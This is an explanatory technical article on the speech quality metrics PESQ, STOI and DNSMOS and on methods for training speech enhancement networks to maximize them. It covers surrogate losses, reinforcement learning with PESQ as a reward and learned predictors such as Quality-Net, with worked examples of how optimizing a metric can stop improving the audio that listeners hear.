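# Speech enhancement trained to maximize PESQ, STOI and DNSMOS scores

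## What do PESQ, STOI and DNSMOS measure?

Speech enhancement processes a noisy or reverberant recording so that the speech in it sounds better or is easier to understand. Phones, video calls and hearing aids depend on it. Most current systems are neural networks that learn from pairs of clean and noisy recordings. Listening tests are the surest way to find out whether such a network works, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly rely on automatic scores. PESQ estimates how good the speech sounds, STOI estimates how much of it a listener would understand, and DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings. Since about 2017, researchers have also trained enhancement models to raise these scores directly. Whether that improves the speech depends on what the scores measure.

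Speech quality and intelligibility are different. A listener may understand every word despite an irritating hiss, or miss words in a clean-sounding recording because the processing has smeared the consonants. Kolbæk, Tan and Jensen (2018), in *Monaural Speech Enhancement Using Deep Neural Networks*, note that older statistical methods can do well on quality when the noise is steady, but generally do not make speech more intelligible.

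### One noisy clip

Take a three-second recording of someone talking in a cafeteria. If $x[n]$ is the $n$-th sample of the clean speech and $z[n]$ the same sample of the noise, the microphone picks up their sum:

$$y[n] = x[n] + z[n]$$

The enhancement task is to recover $x$ from $y$. Researchers usually make their training data with the same equation, by adding recorded noise to clean speech, because real noisy recordings rarely come with a clean version. For example, *The CHiME-7 UDASE task* (Leglaive, Borne and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings of real dinner parties, where every microphone also picks up the other speakers and no clean version of the conversation exists.

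The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how loud the speech is relative to the noise. It is ten times the base-10 logarithm of speech power divided by noise power, expressed in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the speech and noise have equal power. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech.

Most systems first turn the clip into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. Kolbæk and colleagues sample the sound 10,000 times a second, cut it into overlapping 25.6-millisecond frames that start every 12.8 milliseconds, and split each frame into 129 frequencies. Our three-second cafeteria clip becomes roughly 230 frames, or about 30,000 cells. Each cell holds a magnitude (how strong that frequency is) and a phase (where the wave is in its cycle).

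A mask then multiplies each cell by a gain. For frequency $k$ and frame $m$,

$$\hat{x}(k,m) = \hat{g}(k,m)\, y(k,m)$$

where $y(k,m)$ is the noisy magnitude and $\hat{g}(k,m)$ the gain that the network estimates. Suppose a cell in the middle of a vowel has magnitude 5 in the noisy clip and 4 in the clean one. The right gain is 0.8. In a pause between words the noisy magnitude may be 3 and the clean one 0, and there the right gain is 0. The network has to guess both values from the noisy clip alone. The system then takes the masked magnitudes, borrows the phase of the noisy clip, and converts the result back into sound. (Many newer models skip the mask and output a full spectrogram or a waveform, but the task is the same.)

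A gain that is too high leaves noise in, and one that is too low takes speech out. Listeners react to these two mistakes differently.

### What listeners rate

In the basic listening test, each person hears a clip and rates it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average rating is the mean opinion score (MOS). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telephone standards, describes the laboratory version of this test in its recommendation P.800 and a crowdsourced version in P.808. Its recommendation P.835 suits enhancement better because listeners rate the speech signal (SIG), the background noise (BAK) and the overall quality (OVRL) of each clip separately.

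*DNSMOS P.835* (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, 2021) reproduces listeners' ratings from a 2021 noise suppression contest, which show why it matters to rate speech and background noise separately. The unprocessed noisy clips scored 3.89 for SIG, 2.60 for BAK and 2.77 for OVRL. The best system raised BAK by 2.05 points and OVRL by 1.01, and left SIG almost unchanged. Another raised BAK by a full point but lowered SIG by 1.03, and listeners rated its output slightly worse overall than the unprocessed clips. Nearly every system could remove noise by then, but eighteen of the twenty damaged the speech and lowered SIG. The other two raised SIG by only 0.03 and 0.01, within the margin of error.

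Every automatic score is judged against MOS, so the reliability of MOS matters. Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2020) report in *DNSMOS* that on many clips the ratings had a standard deviation of more than one point on the five-point scale. When they ran the crowdsourced P.808 test twice on the same clips, the two sets of clip ratings correlated at only about 0.5 (1 means perfect linear agreement, 0 none). When they averaged the ratings over all the clips from each system, the correlation between runs rose above 0.9. A listening test of this size can therefore rank systems well, but its ratings of single clips are unreliable.

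### PESQ

PESQ stands for Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality. ITU approved it in February 2001 as recommendation P.862. ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) describes it as a way to predict the subjective quality of narrowband telephone handsets and speech codecs, the programs that compress a voice for transmission. An engineer would send a clean recording through a telephone network and compare the output with the original. PESQ is therefore an intrusive metric, meaning that it needs the clean original.

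The computation runs as follows.

1. **Level alignment.** The algorithm scales both recordings to a standard level, so that a merely quieter copy loses nothing. This step has a weakness that enhancement models can exploit.
2. **Time alignment.** It estimates the delay between the two recordings and shifts them into step, since telephone networks delay speech, sometimes by a varying amount.
3. **Auditory transform.** It computes a spectrogram of each recording, groups the frequencies into bands that are narrow at the bottom and wide at the top, as in human hearing, and converts the energy in each band to an estimate of perceived loudness.
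4. **Disturbance.** It subtracts the clean loudness from the degraded loudness in every cell and discards differences too small to hear. One total, $d_{\text{sym}}$, treats additions and omissions alike. A second, $d_{\text{asym}}$, gives extra weight to sound that the processing has added, which listeners tend to find more annoying than sound that has gone missing.
5. **Score.** It averages the disturbances over frequency and time and subtracts them from a maximum: $\text{raw PESQ} = 4.5 - 0.1\, d_{\text{sym}} - 0.0309\, d_{\text{asym}}$.

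Raw PESQ runs from −0.5 to 4.5, which does not line up with the five-point scale of a listening test. To make the two comparable, ITU (2003) added a curve, fitted to a large collection of listening tests, that maps the raw score onto the MOS scale. Then came a wideband version. The original assumes a handset that passes little below 300 Hz or above 3,100 Hz, whereas the extension by ITU (2007) covers 50 to 7,000 Hz and assumes headphones. It has its own curve, which turns a raw score $r$ into

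$$\text{PESQ}_{\text{wideband}} = 0.999 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-1.3669\,r + 3.8224}}$$

The lowest and highest raw scores map to wideband scores of about 1.04 and about 4.64, so even a perfect copy of the clean recording cannot reach 5. The curve also stretches the middle of the scale. Raising the raw score from 2.5 to 3.5 adds 1.29 points to the wideband score, while raising it from 3.5 to 4.5 adds only 0.75.

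The wideband version of PESQ contained a mistake that went uncorrected for more than a decade. According to ITU (2018), the reference software fed the audio to the loudness model at the wrong level, which exaggerated degradations and made scores 0.8 points too low on average. A correction exists, but Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025), in *Navigating PESQ*, found that no openly available program had implemented it and that the uncorrected version had become the de facto standard. On their audio, the correction changed scores by up to 1.30 points, and the gap between raw narrowband and uncorrected wideband scores reached 1.86 points. In the documentation of their corrected software, *PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) Wrapper for Python Users*, the same sample scores 1.61 in narrowband mode, 1.08 in uncorrected wideband and 1.51 in corrected wideband.

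The mistake affects system rankings less than you might expect from these numbers, because scores with and without the correction correlate about equally well with listeners' ratings. But it matters a lot when someone compares PESQ values from different papers without checking which version each used.

The ITU deleted PESQ and its extensions from its recommendations on 5 January 2024 and now refers readers to a successor, POLQA, but researchers have not switched. Torcoli and colleagues found over 4,600 Google Scholar results for PESQ for 2024 and little more than 100 for POLQA, a gap they attribute mainly to the many free implementations of PESQ. But PESQ was developed for telephony. De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) point out in *The PESQetarian* that it was not developed to judge enhancement models, and that a neural network can produce kinds of distortion its designers never meant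 it to penalize.

### STOI

Short-Time Objective Intelligibility (STOI) is also intrusive, but it omits most of what PESQ measures. It is based on the observation that people understand speech largely by following how the energy in each frequency region rises and falls with each syllable, over a few tenths of a second. Kolbæk and colleagues note that fluctuations slower than 7 per second are critical.

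STOI first groups the cells of the spectrogram into 15 bands, each a third of an octave wide, with centres from 150 Hz to about 3.8 kHz. For band $j$ and frame $m$ the envelope is the square root of the summed squared magnitudes:

$$X_j(m) = \sqrt{\sum_{k \in \text{band } j} x(k,m)^2}$$

It then takes 30 consecutive frames, which span 384 milliseconds, as one segment. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the 30 envelope values of the clean speech in one band, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ for those of the processed speech, and $\mu$ for the mean of each. The score of the segment is the ordinary correlation between the two:

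$$\frac{(\mathbf{x}-\mu_{\mathbf{x}})^T(\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mu_{\hat{\mathbf{x}}})}{\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mu_{\mathbf{x}}\rVert\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mu_{\hat{\mathbf{x}}}\rVert}$$

STOI is the average of this number over all bands and segments. The full measure also clips the processed envelope before computing the correlation, which limits how much one badly degraded frame can lower a segment's score.

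A four-frame segment shows how the correlation behaves. Suppose the clean envelope is (1, 3, 5, 3), a syllable that swells and fades. Its mean is 3, so its deviations from the mean are (−2, 0, 2, 0). If a plate clatters during the first frame, the noisy envelope becomes (5, 3, 5, 3), with deviations (1, −1, 1, −1). The products of the paired deviations sum to −2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 0, so the correlation is zero because the noise has hidden the swell. If an enhancement model halves the error in the first frame, it outputs (3, 3, 5, 3), with deviations (−0.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5). The products now sum to 4, and dividing by the lengths of the two deviation vectors, √8 and √3, gives a correlation of 0.82.

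If the model had output (0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 1.5), which is the clean envelope at half the loudness, the correlation would have been exactly 1, because STOI does not depend on the overall level of a band within a segment. STOI also uses only the band envelopes, so two outputs that distribute energy differently inside a band can get the same score but sound different.

The percentage of words a listener would understand at a given STOI value depends on the speech material. In the experiments of Kolbæk and colleagues, unprocessed speech in six-voice babble scored 0.59 at −5 dB, 0.72 at 0 dB and 0.83 at 5 dB. A score of 0.72 does not mean that a listener would understand 72% of the words. de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, describe intelligibility as always rising with ESTOI, an extended version of STOI, but along a curve that differs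 between datasets.

### DNSMOS

PESQ and STOI are formulas that experts designed to compare a processed recording with a clean reference. DNSMOS is a neural network that Microsoft researchers trained on human ratings. It is non-intrusive, meaning that it needs only the processed recording, so researchers can apply it to real recordings that have no clean reference, such as the dinner-party recordings used by Leglaive and colleagues.

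To train the first version of DNSMOS in 2020, Reddy and colleagues ran 600 noisy clips through more than 200 noise suppression methods and collected crowdsourced ratings of the roughly 120,000 resulting clips. The network takes nine seconds of audio as a spectrogram of 900 frames by 120 frequency bands, passes it through a few convolutional layers (filters that respond to local patterns), and outputs a single predicted MOS. Training minimizes the squared difference between that prediction and the listeners' average rating.

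Each system's average DNSMOS score correlated at 0.93 with its average listener rating among the entries to a 2020 noise suppression contest. The correlation was 0.78 for PESQ, 0.79 for POLQA and 0.23 for the plain signal-to-distortion ratio. PESQ and POLQA scores for a cluster of systems were also much lower than listeners' ratings, apparently because both metrics penalize certain artifacts more heavily than people do.

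The network did less well on speech unlike its training data, which was mostly English with little emotion. On a later contest that included singing, shouting and tonal languages, the basic network's rank correlation fell to 0.65 overall and 0.36 on singing alone. Reddy and colleagues brought the overall correlation back to about 0.90 by training further networks on a blend of the human ratings and earlier networks' predictions.

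The second version, from 2021, predicts the three P.835 ratings. Its training set is smaller, about 30,000 clips from some 40 noise suppression models, and most of the SIG and OVRL ratings lie between 3 and 4. One network outputs SIG, BAK and OVRL together, and a second outputs SIG alone, because SIG proved much the hardest to predict. On 850 new clips processed by 17 of Microsoft's own suppressors, Reddy and colleagues report these correlations with listeners:

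| | SIG | BAK | OVRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over each system | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Single clips | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

For training, the bottom row is more relevant than the more commonly quoted top row, because a training procedure scores clips individually or in small batches rather than averaging over 850 of them. Part of the network's shortfall comes from the listeners, since two runs of the P.835 test on the same clips agree only at about 0.7 to 0.8.

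Turning up the volume can change a DNSMOS score, because people rate quiet clips lower and the designers deliberately kept this sensitivity in the network. Leglaive and colleagues therefore had contestants bring every output to the same loudness before computing the score. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *MetricGAN-U*, computed the 2020 version of DNSMOS on a standard test set and got 3.05 for the noisy speech and 3.57 for the clean originals. Perfect enhancement would therefore raise the score on that set by only about half a point, though nothing in the network prevents a processed clip from scoring above the clean one. The network also cannot detect whether the words in the output are the ones the speaker said.

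### The other scores, and the usual test set

Several more metrics appear alongside these three, mostly as a check on them.

SI-SDR, the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio, measures in decibels how closely the output waveform matches the clean one, ignoring differences in overall loudness. It rescales the clean waveform $s$ by the factor $\alpha$ that best fits the output $\hat{s}$, then computes $10\log_{10}\left(\lVert \alpha s\rVert^2 / \lVert \alpha s-\hat{s}\rVert^2\right)$. It contains no model of hearing, so an inaudible error can lower the score as much as an obvious one.

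POLQA (Perceptual Objective Listening Quality Analysis, ITU recommendation P.863) compares processed speech with clean speech, much as PESQ does, but it is improved for modern networks and supports the full range of audible frequencies. ITU warns that POLQA cannot replace subjective testing, according to the scope text reproduced by GlobalSpec.

CSIG, CBAK and COVL are composite scores that estimate the three P.835 ratings. Each is a weighted sum of PESQ and simpler measures of spectral distance and noise level, with weights fitted to listeners' ratings. PESQ has the most influence on all three, so reporting these scores alongside PESQ adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

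Most models in this literature are trained and compared on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a small public dataset of English speech with added noise. The training set has 11,572 utterances by 28 speakers, at signal-to-noise ratios of 0, 5, 10 and 15 dB. The test set has 824 utterances by two other speakers, with noises not used in training, at 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5 dB. These conditions are mild, and many utterances are short. POLQA requires about three seconds of active speech, so de Oliveira and colleagues could compute it for only 56% of the test set.

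Every improvement on this set is measured against the unprocessed test clips. The DNSMOS value below comes from de Oliveira and colleagues (2024), and the other values come from de Oliveira and colleagues (2026).

| Score | Needs the clean original | Unprocessed VoiceBank-DEMAND test speech |
|---|---|---|
| PESQ (wideband, uncorrected) | yes | 1.97 |
| ESTOI | yes | 0.79 |
| SI-SDR | yes | 8.4 dB |
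| POLQA | yes | 3.23 (long enough clips only) |
| CSIG / CBAK / COVL | yes | 3.49 / 2.55 / 2.74 |
| DNSMOS OVRL | no | 2.69 |

The same recordings score 1.97 on PESQ and 3.23 on POLQA, although both nominally use the same five-point scale. Part of the gap comes from the uncorrected level error in wideband PESQ, and part comes from the short clips that POLQA leaves out.

### Goodhart's law and two kinds of error

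The standard worry about training on any of these scores is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Distinguishing two errors helps show where the problem arises.

Many metrics are awkward to train on directly, because a neural network learns by following gradients (the direction in which a small change of output would raise the score) and a program like PESQ does not supply them. Researchers therefore often train on a surrogate, a differentiable stand-in that they write by hand or teach a second network to compute. Let $S$ be the value the surrogate gives a clip, $M$ the value of the real metric, and $L$ the listeners' average rating on the same scale. Then

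$$S - L = (S - M) + (M - L)$$

The first bracket is surrogate error and the second is metric error.

Surrogate error is easy to measure by running both the surrogate and the official metric. The hand-written PyTorch version of PESQ that Torcoli and colleagues tested typically differed from the official code by 0.14 points, and by much more on some clips. Kolbæk and colleagues dropped the clipping step from STOI to get simple gradients. Unprocessed speech in speech-shaped noise at −5 dB scores 0.36 on their simplified measure and 0.61 on real STOI. This gap is harmless as long as the two scores rise and fall together.

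Networks trained to imitate PESQ do not always predict it accurately. In 2026 experiments, de Oliveira and colleagues took a network that had learned to imitate PESQ on VoiceBank-DEMAND and tested it on a harder set of recordings, EARS-WHAM. It predicted 1.61 for the unprocessed speech, whose true PESQ was 1.24, and 1.75 for the same speech after enhancement, whose true PESQ was 2.16. Enhancement raised the true PESQ by 0.92, but the network's prediction rose by only 0.14.

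Metric error is harder to measure because it requires a listening test. A better surrogate doesn't reduce it, because even a perfect differentiable copy of PESQ would reproduce all of PESQ's mistakes. DNSMOS is already a neural network, so anyone who has its weights can train on it without a surrogate, which leaves only metric error.

The size of a metric's error is also a poor guide to how much it can harm training. Wideband PESQ scores are 0.8 points too low on average, but if they were too low by the same amount on every clip, training would not suffer, because any change that raised the score would also raise the listeners' rating. The dangerous errors are those a model can increase by changing its output. Researchers validate metrics on existing systems, and a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9 describes how a metric behaves on those systems. Training favors whatever output scores highest, including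 outputs unlike anything in the validation set.

Torcoli and colleagues found a case of this. In two listening tests of enhanced speech, wideband PESQ correlated with the ratings at 0.73 or better. In a third, which included a model that its developers had optimized for PESQ, the correlation was 0.28. Torcoli and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that PESQ scores had gone up without a matching gain in perceived quality. The tests also used different recordings and different systems, which may account for part of the drop.

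## How can a quality score be turned into a training objective?

The usual way to train an enhancement network makes no use of a quality score. The network processes a noisy clip, a program compares the result with the clean original, and training reduces the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared difference between the two:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\hat{x}[n]-x[n]\right)^2$$

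Here $x[n]$ is a sample of the clean speech, $\hat{x}[n]$ the same sample of the output, and $N$ the number of samples. Many systems compute the same average over the cells of a spectrogram. MSE takes little computation and has a simple gradient. No network reaches an MSE of zero, which would mean perfect enhancement, and above zero a smaller MSE does not guarantee better-sounding speech. Xu, Strake and Fingscheidt (2021), in *Deep Noise Suppression Maximizing Non-Differentiable PESQ Mediated by a Non-Intrusive PESQNet*, note that the problem is worst in heavy noise, where training on MSE can leave badly distorted speech and unnatural residual noise.

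MSE penalizes all errors of the same size equally, although listeners don't hear them as equally bad. PESQ accounts for this with a rule that *End-to-End Multi-Task Denoising for the Joint Optimization of Perceptual Speech Metric* (Kim, El-Khamy and Lee, 2019) gives in full. The rule shrinks every loudness difference by a quarter of the smaller of the two loudness values, and ignores the difference if nothing remains. If a cell has a clean loudness of 8 and an output loudness of 9, the reduction is 2, so the difference of 1 is ignored. In a quieter cell, with a clean loudness of 1 and an output loudness of 2, the reduction is only 0.25, so 0.75 of the difference still counts. A squared error computed on these loudness values would be 1 in both cells.

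In *DNN-based Source Enhancement to Increase Objective Sound Quality Assessment Score*, Koizumi, Niwa and colleagues (2018) trained a network to raise PESQ and compared its PESQ gains with its MSE during training at four noise levels. The two were barely correlated, with coefficients between −0.12 and 0.09, and at most noise levels MSE did not fall as PESQ rose.

### Why PESQ has no usable gradient

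Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through every operation that produced it and computes, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This requires a derivative for every operation, but the official PESQ program returns only a single number for a whole recording, without derivatives.

Only part of PESQ can be differentiated by hand, because several of its steps are searches or thresholds. Time alignment searches for the best delay, and a small change in the enhanced speech usually leaves that delay unchanged but sometimes makes it jump. PESQ also tries again to align stretches with very large disturbances.

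The asymmetric disturbance, which penalizes added sound, shows what a threshold does to a gradient. PESQ multiplies the disturbance in each frequency band by a factor

$$h = \left(\frac{\hat{B}+50}{B+50}\right)^{1.2}$$

where $B$ is the power of the clean speech in that band and $\hat{B}$ the power of the output. If $h$ is below 3, PESQ sets it to 0, and if it is above 12, PESQ sets it to 12. With a clean power of 1,000, the output power must exceed roughly 2,570 before the asymmetric term registers any added sound. Below that point the term is zero and so is its gradient, and a network that brings the output power down from 2,000 to 1,500 gets no credit from it. (The symmetric disturbance can still register the change.) At the threshold itself the factor leaps from 0 to 3.

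Estimating the gradient by changing one weight at a time and rerunning PESQ would take millions of PESQ runs per update for a network with millions of weights. Researchers have tried three methods that need less computation.

### Rewriting PESQ so that it has a gradient

In 2018, Martín-Doñas, Gomez and colleagues, in *A Deep Learning Loss Function*, built a loss out of the parts of PESQ that they could differentiate. They called it PMSQE, the perceptual metric for speech quality evaluation. It converts the clean and enhanced spectra to loudness with PESQ's own constants, computes a symmetric disturbance $D^{(s)}_t$ and an asymmetric disturbance $D^{(a)}_t$ for each frame $t$, and adds them to the squared error between the log spectra:

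$$J = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\text{MSE}_t + \alpha D^{(s)}_t + \beta D^{(a)}_t\right)$$

$T$ is the number of frames in a training batch. The weight $\beta$ is set to 0.309 times $\alpha$, the same ratio as between the weights of the two disturbances in PESQ's formula, and 0.1 worked well for $\alpha$ in tests on a separate dataset. The MSE term has to stay because PMSQE keeps PESQ's thresholds, and Martín-Doñas and colleagues warn that the disturbances alone could send training in the wrong direction.

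PMSQE differs from PESQ in several steps. PESQ averages disturbances over time in two stages that give extra weight to the worst moments, whereas PMSQE takes a plain mean over frames. PMSQE sets the level from the spectra, because no waveform is available at that point in training, and it does not search for delays. It corrects short-term changes in volume but does not smooth the correction over time.

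Another change is meant to stop the network from exploiting PESQ. Listeners hardly mind a constant coloration, such as the tone of a particular telephone line, so PESQ adjusts the clean spectrum towards the degraded one, by up to 20 dB in each band, before comparing them. In training, this would let the network's output change the target it is compared with, so Martín-Doñas and colleagues adjust the enhanced spectrum instead.

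They tested PMSQE on English speech, using speakers and noises absent from the training data. Unprocessed speech scored 2.28 on narrowband PESQ, a network trained on MSE reached 2.55, and the same network trained on PMSQE reached 2.69. The average signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR) barely changed, but PMSQE improved it by about 1 dB in the heaviest noise and worsened it by 1.7 dB in the lightest. Twenty-three listeners also compared PMSQE with a frequency-weighted version of MSE, on a scale from −3 to 3 where 0 means no difference. They preferred PMSQE at every noise level, by slightly more than 1 point on average.

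*On Loss Functions for Supervised Monaural Time-Domain Speech Enhancement* (2019) describes PMSQE as essentially mean squared error on log spectra with some perceptual terms added, and compares it with PESQ on noisy speech at a range of noise levels. None of that speech had been processed by a network, so whether minimizing PMSQE also raises PESQ has to be checked for each network.

Kim and colleagues stayed closer to the original. Their version works on the output waveform, keeps the two-stage averaging and ends with PESQ's raw-score formula. They removed the delay search and the second pass over badly aligned stretches because training pairs are already aligned. They also removed a recursive filter, in which each output sample depends on all the earlier ones, because backpropagation would have had to trace that dependence through the whole recording.

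They combined this PESQ loss with one based on SDR, and compared the combination with the SDR loss alone on the same network. The combination raised PESQ at all six noise levels tested, for instance from 1.65 to 1.89 at 0 dB, and raised SDR slightly at all six. On VoiceBank-DEMAND it reached a PESQ of 3.01. All of these scores were computed automatically, without a listening test.

The free package torch-pesq builds on both papers and makes this kind of loss easy to add to any model written in PyTorch, a common toolkit for neural networks. It too leaves out time alignment, which matters little because, as de Oliveira and colleagues point out, an enhancement model's output is already aligned with its input. It sets the level with a recursive filter, whereas the official program weights frequencies. According to AudioLabs' *API Docs*, the loss also skips the final curve that maps raw PESQ onto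 the five-point scale. That curve flattens at both ends, and at a raw score of 1, which indicates a very noisy clip, its slope is less than a third of the slope in the middle. Keeping the curve would therefore weaken the gradients from the noisiest clips.

The torch-pesq documentation, AudioLabs' *Loss function inspired by the PESQ score*, recommends combining the PESQ loss with SI-SDR because the PESQ loss alone does not work well for noise suppression. In the developers' own test, the combination raised PESQ by about 0.1 points over a plain waveform loss, distorted speech slightly less and made training steadier. A diffusion model that de Oliveira and colleagues examined in 2026 adds the torch-pesq loss to its main loss with a weight of 0.0005 or 0.001.

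### Treating the score as a reward

Rewriting a metric as a training loss requires knowing how the metric works, and the rewritten version doesn't match the original exactly. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because it needs only the score. The network produces several outputs, the official program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Koizumi and colleagues took the idea from programs that learn to play Go, which strengthen the moves that led to a win. In their first system, in 2017, the network could only choose from a fixed set of 32 mask templates. The 2018 version can produce any mask. For each cell of the spectrogram the network outputs a gain and a variance, which together define a probability distribution over possible outputs. Training draws $K$ random outputs for each of $I$ noisy utterances and runs PESQ on every one. If $Z_{ik}$ is the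 score of the $k$-th output for utterance $i$, and $\bar{Z}_i$ the average score for that utterance, the estimated gradient is

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\frac{1}{K\,T_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(Z_{ik}-\bar{Z}_i\right)\sum_{\tau=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta\!\left(\hat{S}_{ik\tau}\mid X_{i\tau}\right)$$

$T_i$ is the number of frames in the utterance, $X_{i\tau}$ is the noisy input in frame $\tau$, $\hat{S}_{ik\tau}$ is the sampled output, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The last term gives the change in weights that would make the sampled output more probable. Training differentiates only the network's probability formula, so PESQ can remain a black box.

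Suppose the network produces three versions of our cafeteria clip and they score 2.0, 2.1 and 2.5. The average is 2.2, so the three versions get weights of −0.2, −0.1 and +0.3. The update makes the third version more likely and the other two less likely. Without subtracting the average, the update would mostly reflect how noisy each clip was originally. In these experiments, unprocessed speech scored 2.64 at 12 dB and 1.27 at −6 dB.

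The method requires a lot of computation. Each update used 20 samples of each of 10 utterances, which required 200 runs of PESQ. Training took two days on one graphics processor, with 10,000 updates and two million PESQ runs. The method is also noisy, because each sample gets only one score for tens of thousands of cells. A sample may improve the vowels and damage the pauses, and only averaging over many samples separates the two effects. Kawanaka, Koizumi and colleagues (2020) identify the huge number of samples needed for stable training as the method's main problem in *Stable Training of DNN for Speech Enhancement*.

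Koizumi and colleagues kept training stable by starting from a network that already worked and limiting the changes in each trial. That network had been trained conventionally, to maximize the probability of the clean speech given the noisy input. In each trial, only about 5% of the time-frequency cells took a random gain, and no gain could move by more than 0.05.

The gains were correspondingly modest. PESQ rose by about 0.1 at every noise level, for instance from 2.65 to 2.76 at 6 dB, while STOI at 6 dB fell slightly, from 0.915 to 0.906. Even with 128 templates, the template method reached a PESQ of only 2.61 at 6 dB, below the conventional network. Sixteen listeners rated 20 clips from each method at 6 dB and gave the PESQ-trained network higher ratings than its starting point for speech, background and overall quality. In one clip that the paper analyzes, the network removed more noise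 even where this distorted speech at middle and high frequencies. At 6 dB, these listeners evidently preferred less noise even with some distortion.

Zhang and colleagues, also in 2018, estimated the gradient of the original PESQ by directional sampling. In its simplest form, this kind of method moves all the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u$ and measures how the score $M$ changes:

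$$g \approx \frac{M(\theta+\epsilon u)-M(\theta)}{\epsilon}\,u$$

If a small change to the network's weights raises the score, training moves the weights further in that direction, and if the score falls, it moves them the opposite way. Each trial measures the slope in only one of millions of directions, so a usable gradient takes many trials.

In *MetricGAN*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2019) tried a similar method as a baseline and found it very sensitive to settings such as the initial weights and the size of the random steps. Starting from a conventionally trained network, the method raised PESQ from 2.033 to 2.098 but lowered STOI from 0.753 to 0.743. When they tried to raise STOI with it, they got no improvement.

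Both sampling methods have the advantage of optimizing the official score, so they have no surrogate error. Any problems come from sampling noise or from PESQ itself.

### Training a network to predict PESQ

In *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019) wanted a gradient that takes as little compute as that of a handwritten loss and doesn't require knowing how PESQ works. They trained a neural network, Quality-Net, to predict PESQ and then used its prediction as the loss, since a neural network has derivatives everywhere training needs them.

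Quality-Net takes the magnitude spectrograms of a processed clip and its clean original. Four convolutional layers extract patterns, an averaging step reduces clips of any length to 50 numbers, and three further layers turn these into one predicted score. It was trained on noisy clips and the outputs of a conventionally trained enhancement model, each labelled with its true PESQ. Spectral normalization, a constraint that limits how much the prediction can change when the spectrogram changes slightly, led to higher PESQ in preliminary tests.

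Then they froze Quality-Net's weights and attached it to the output of an enhancement network that they had already trained on MSE. From there on, they changed only the enhancement network's weights, so as to minimize

$$\sum_{u=1}^{U}\Big(1 - Q\big(N_u \otimes G(N_u),\, C_u\big)\Big)^2$$

$N_u$ and $C_u$ are the noisy and clean spectrograms of utterance $u$, and $U$ is the number of utterances. $G(N_u)$ is the mask that the enhancement network produces, $\otimes$ multiplies the mask and the noisy spectrogram cell by cell, and $Q$ is Quality-Net's prediction on a scale where 1 is the highest PESQ. The loss reaches zero only when Quality-Net predicts a perfect score for every utterance. This prediction is the only part of the loss that ties the output to the clean speech. The mask stays between 0 and 1 to keep the network from adding artifacts.

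The main experiment used TIMIT, a collection of recorded English sentences, with noises absent from the training data. The experiment included PMSQE, a hand-designed surrogate, so the table compares hand-designed and learned surrogates on the same clips. The table's scores are averages over five noise levels.

| Enhancement network | Loss | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unprocessed) | – | 1.995 | 0.800 |
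| Feed-forward | MSE | 2.221 | 0.759 |
| Feed-forward | PMSQE | 2.444 | 0.786 |
| Recurrent | MSE | 2.467 | 0.852 |
| Recurrent | PMSQE | 2.476 | 0.805 |
| Recurrent | MSE, then Quality-Net | 2.569 | 0.848 |

PMSQE greatly improved the simple feed-forward network. On the stronger recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, it raised the score by 0.30 points in the heaviest noise but lowered it by 0.39 in the lightest, so the average barely changed. Quality-Net raised the score by about 0.1 at every noise level and left STOI nearly unchanged.

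The PESQ gain was larger on VoiceBank-DEMAND, where fine-tuning with Quality-Net raised the MSE-trained recurrent network's score from 2.529 to 2.713. STOI fell from 0.935 to 0.932.

For the listening test, Fu and colleagues drew 20 pairs of clips at random from the TIMIT test set. Each pair contained the same utterance processed by the MSE-trained network and by the version fine-tuned with Quality-Net, in random order. Fifteen listeners picked the clip with better quality from each pair. They preferred the Quality-Net version (p = 0.00027), so the higher PESQ came with better-sounding speech in this test.

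Fine-tuning raised PESQ within a few iterations, each one update on a small batch of clips. With further training, the true PESQ scores began to fall while Quality-Net's predictions kept rising.

### Why a frozen predictor fails

Fu and colleagues explain that Quality-Net had not been trained on the kind of speech the updated network was producing. They compare the result to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a neural network to make large mistakes. Xu and colleagues give the same explanation.

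The failure is that surrogate error grows as the model is optimized. An update that raises the predicted score may raise the true score, the error, or both, and the gradient of the prediction does not indicate which.

Suppose an enhancement network has one control, the strength of its noise removal, which it can set anywhere from 0 to 4. A predictor trained only on clips made at settings 0 and 1 has learned that raising the setting by 1 adds 0.15 points to the quality score, which is correct for those clips.

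| Strength | True PESQ | Predicted PESQ | Surrogate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.70 | 2.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 3.10 | 0.60 |

Training maximizes the predicted score, so it ends at setting 4. The first two steps improve the true score. After that, the noise removal starts to damage the speech and the true score falls back to where it began, while the predicted score rises at the same rate throughout. Testing the predictor on its own training clips would have shown no error.

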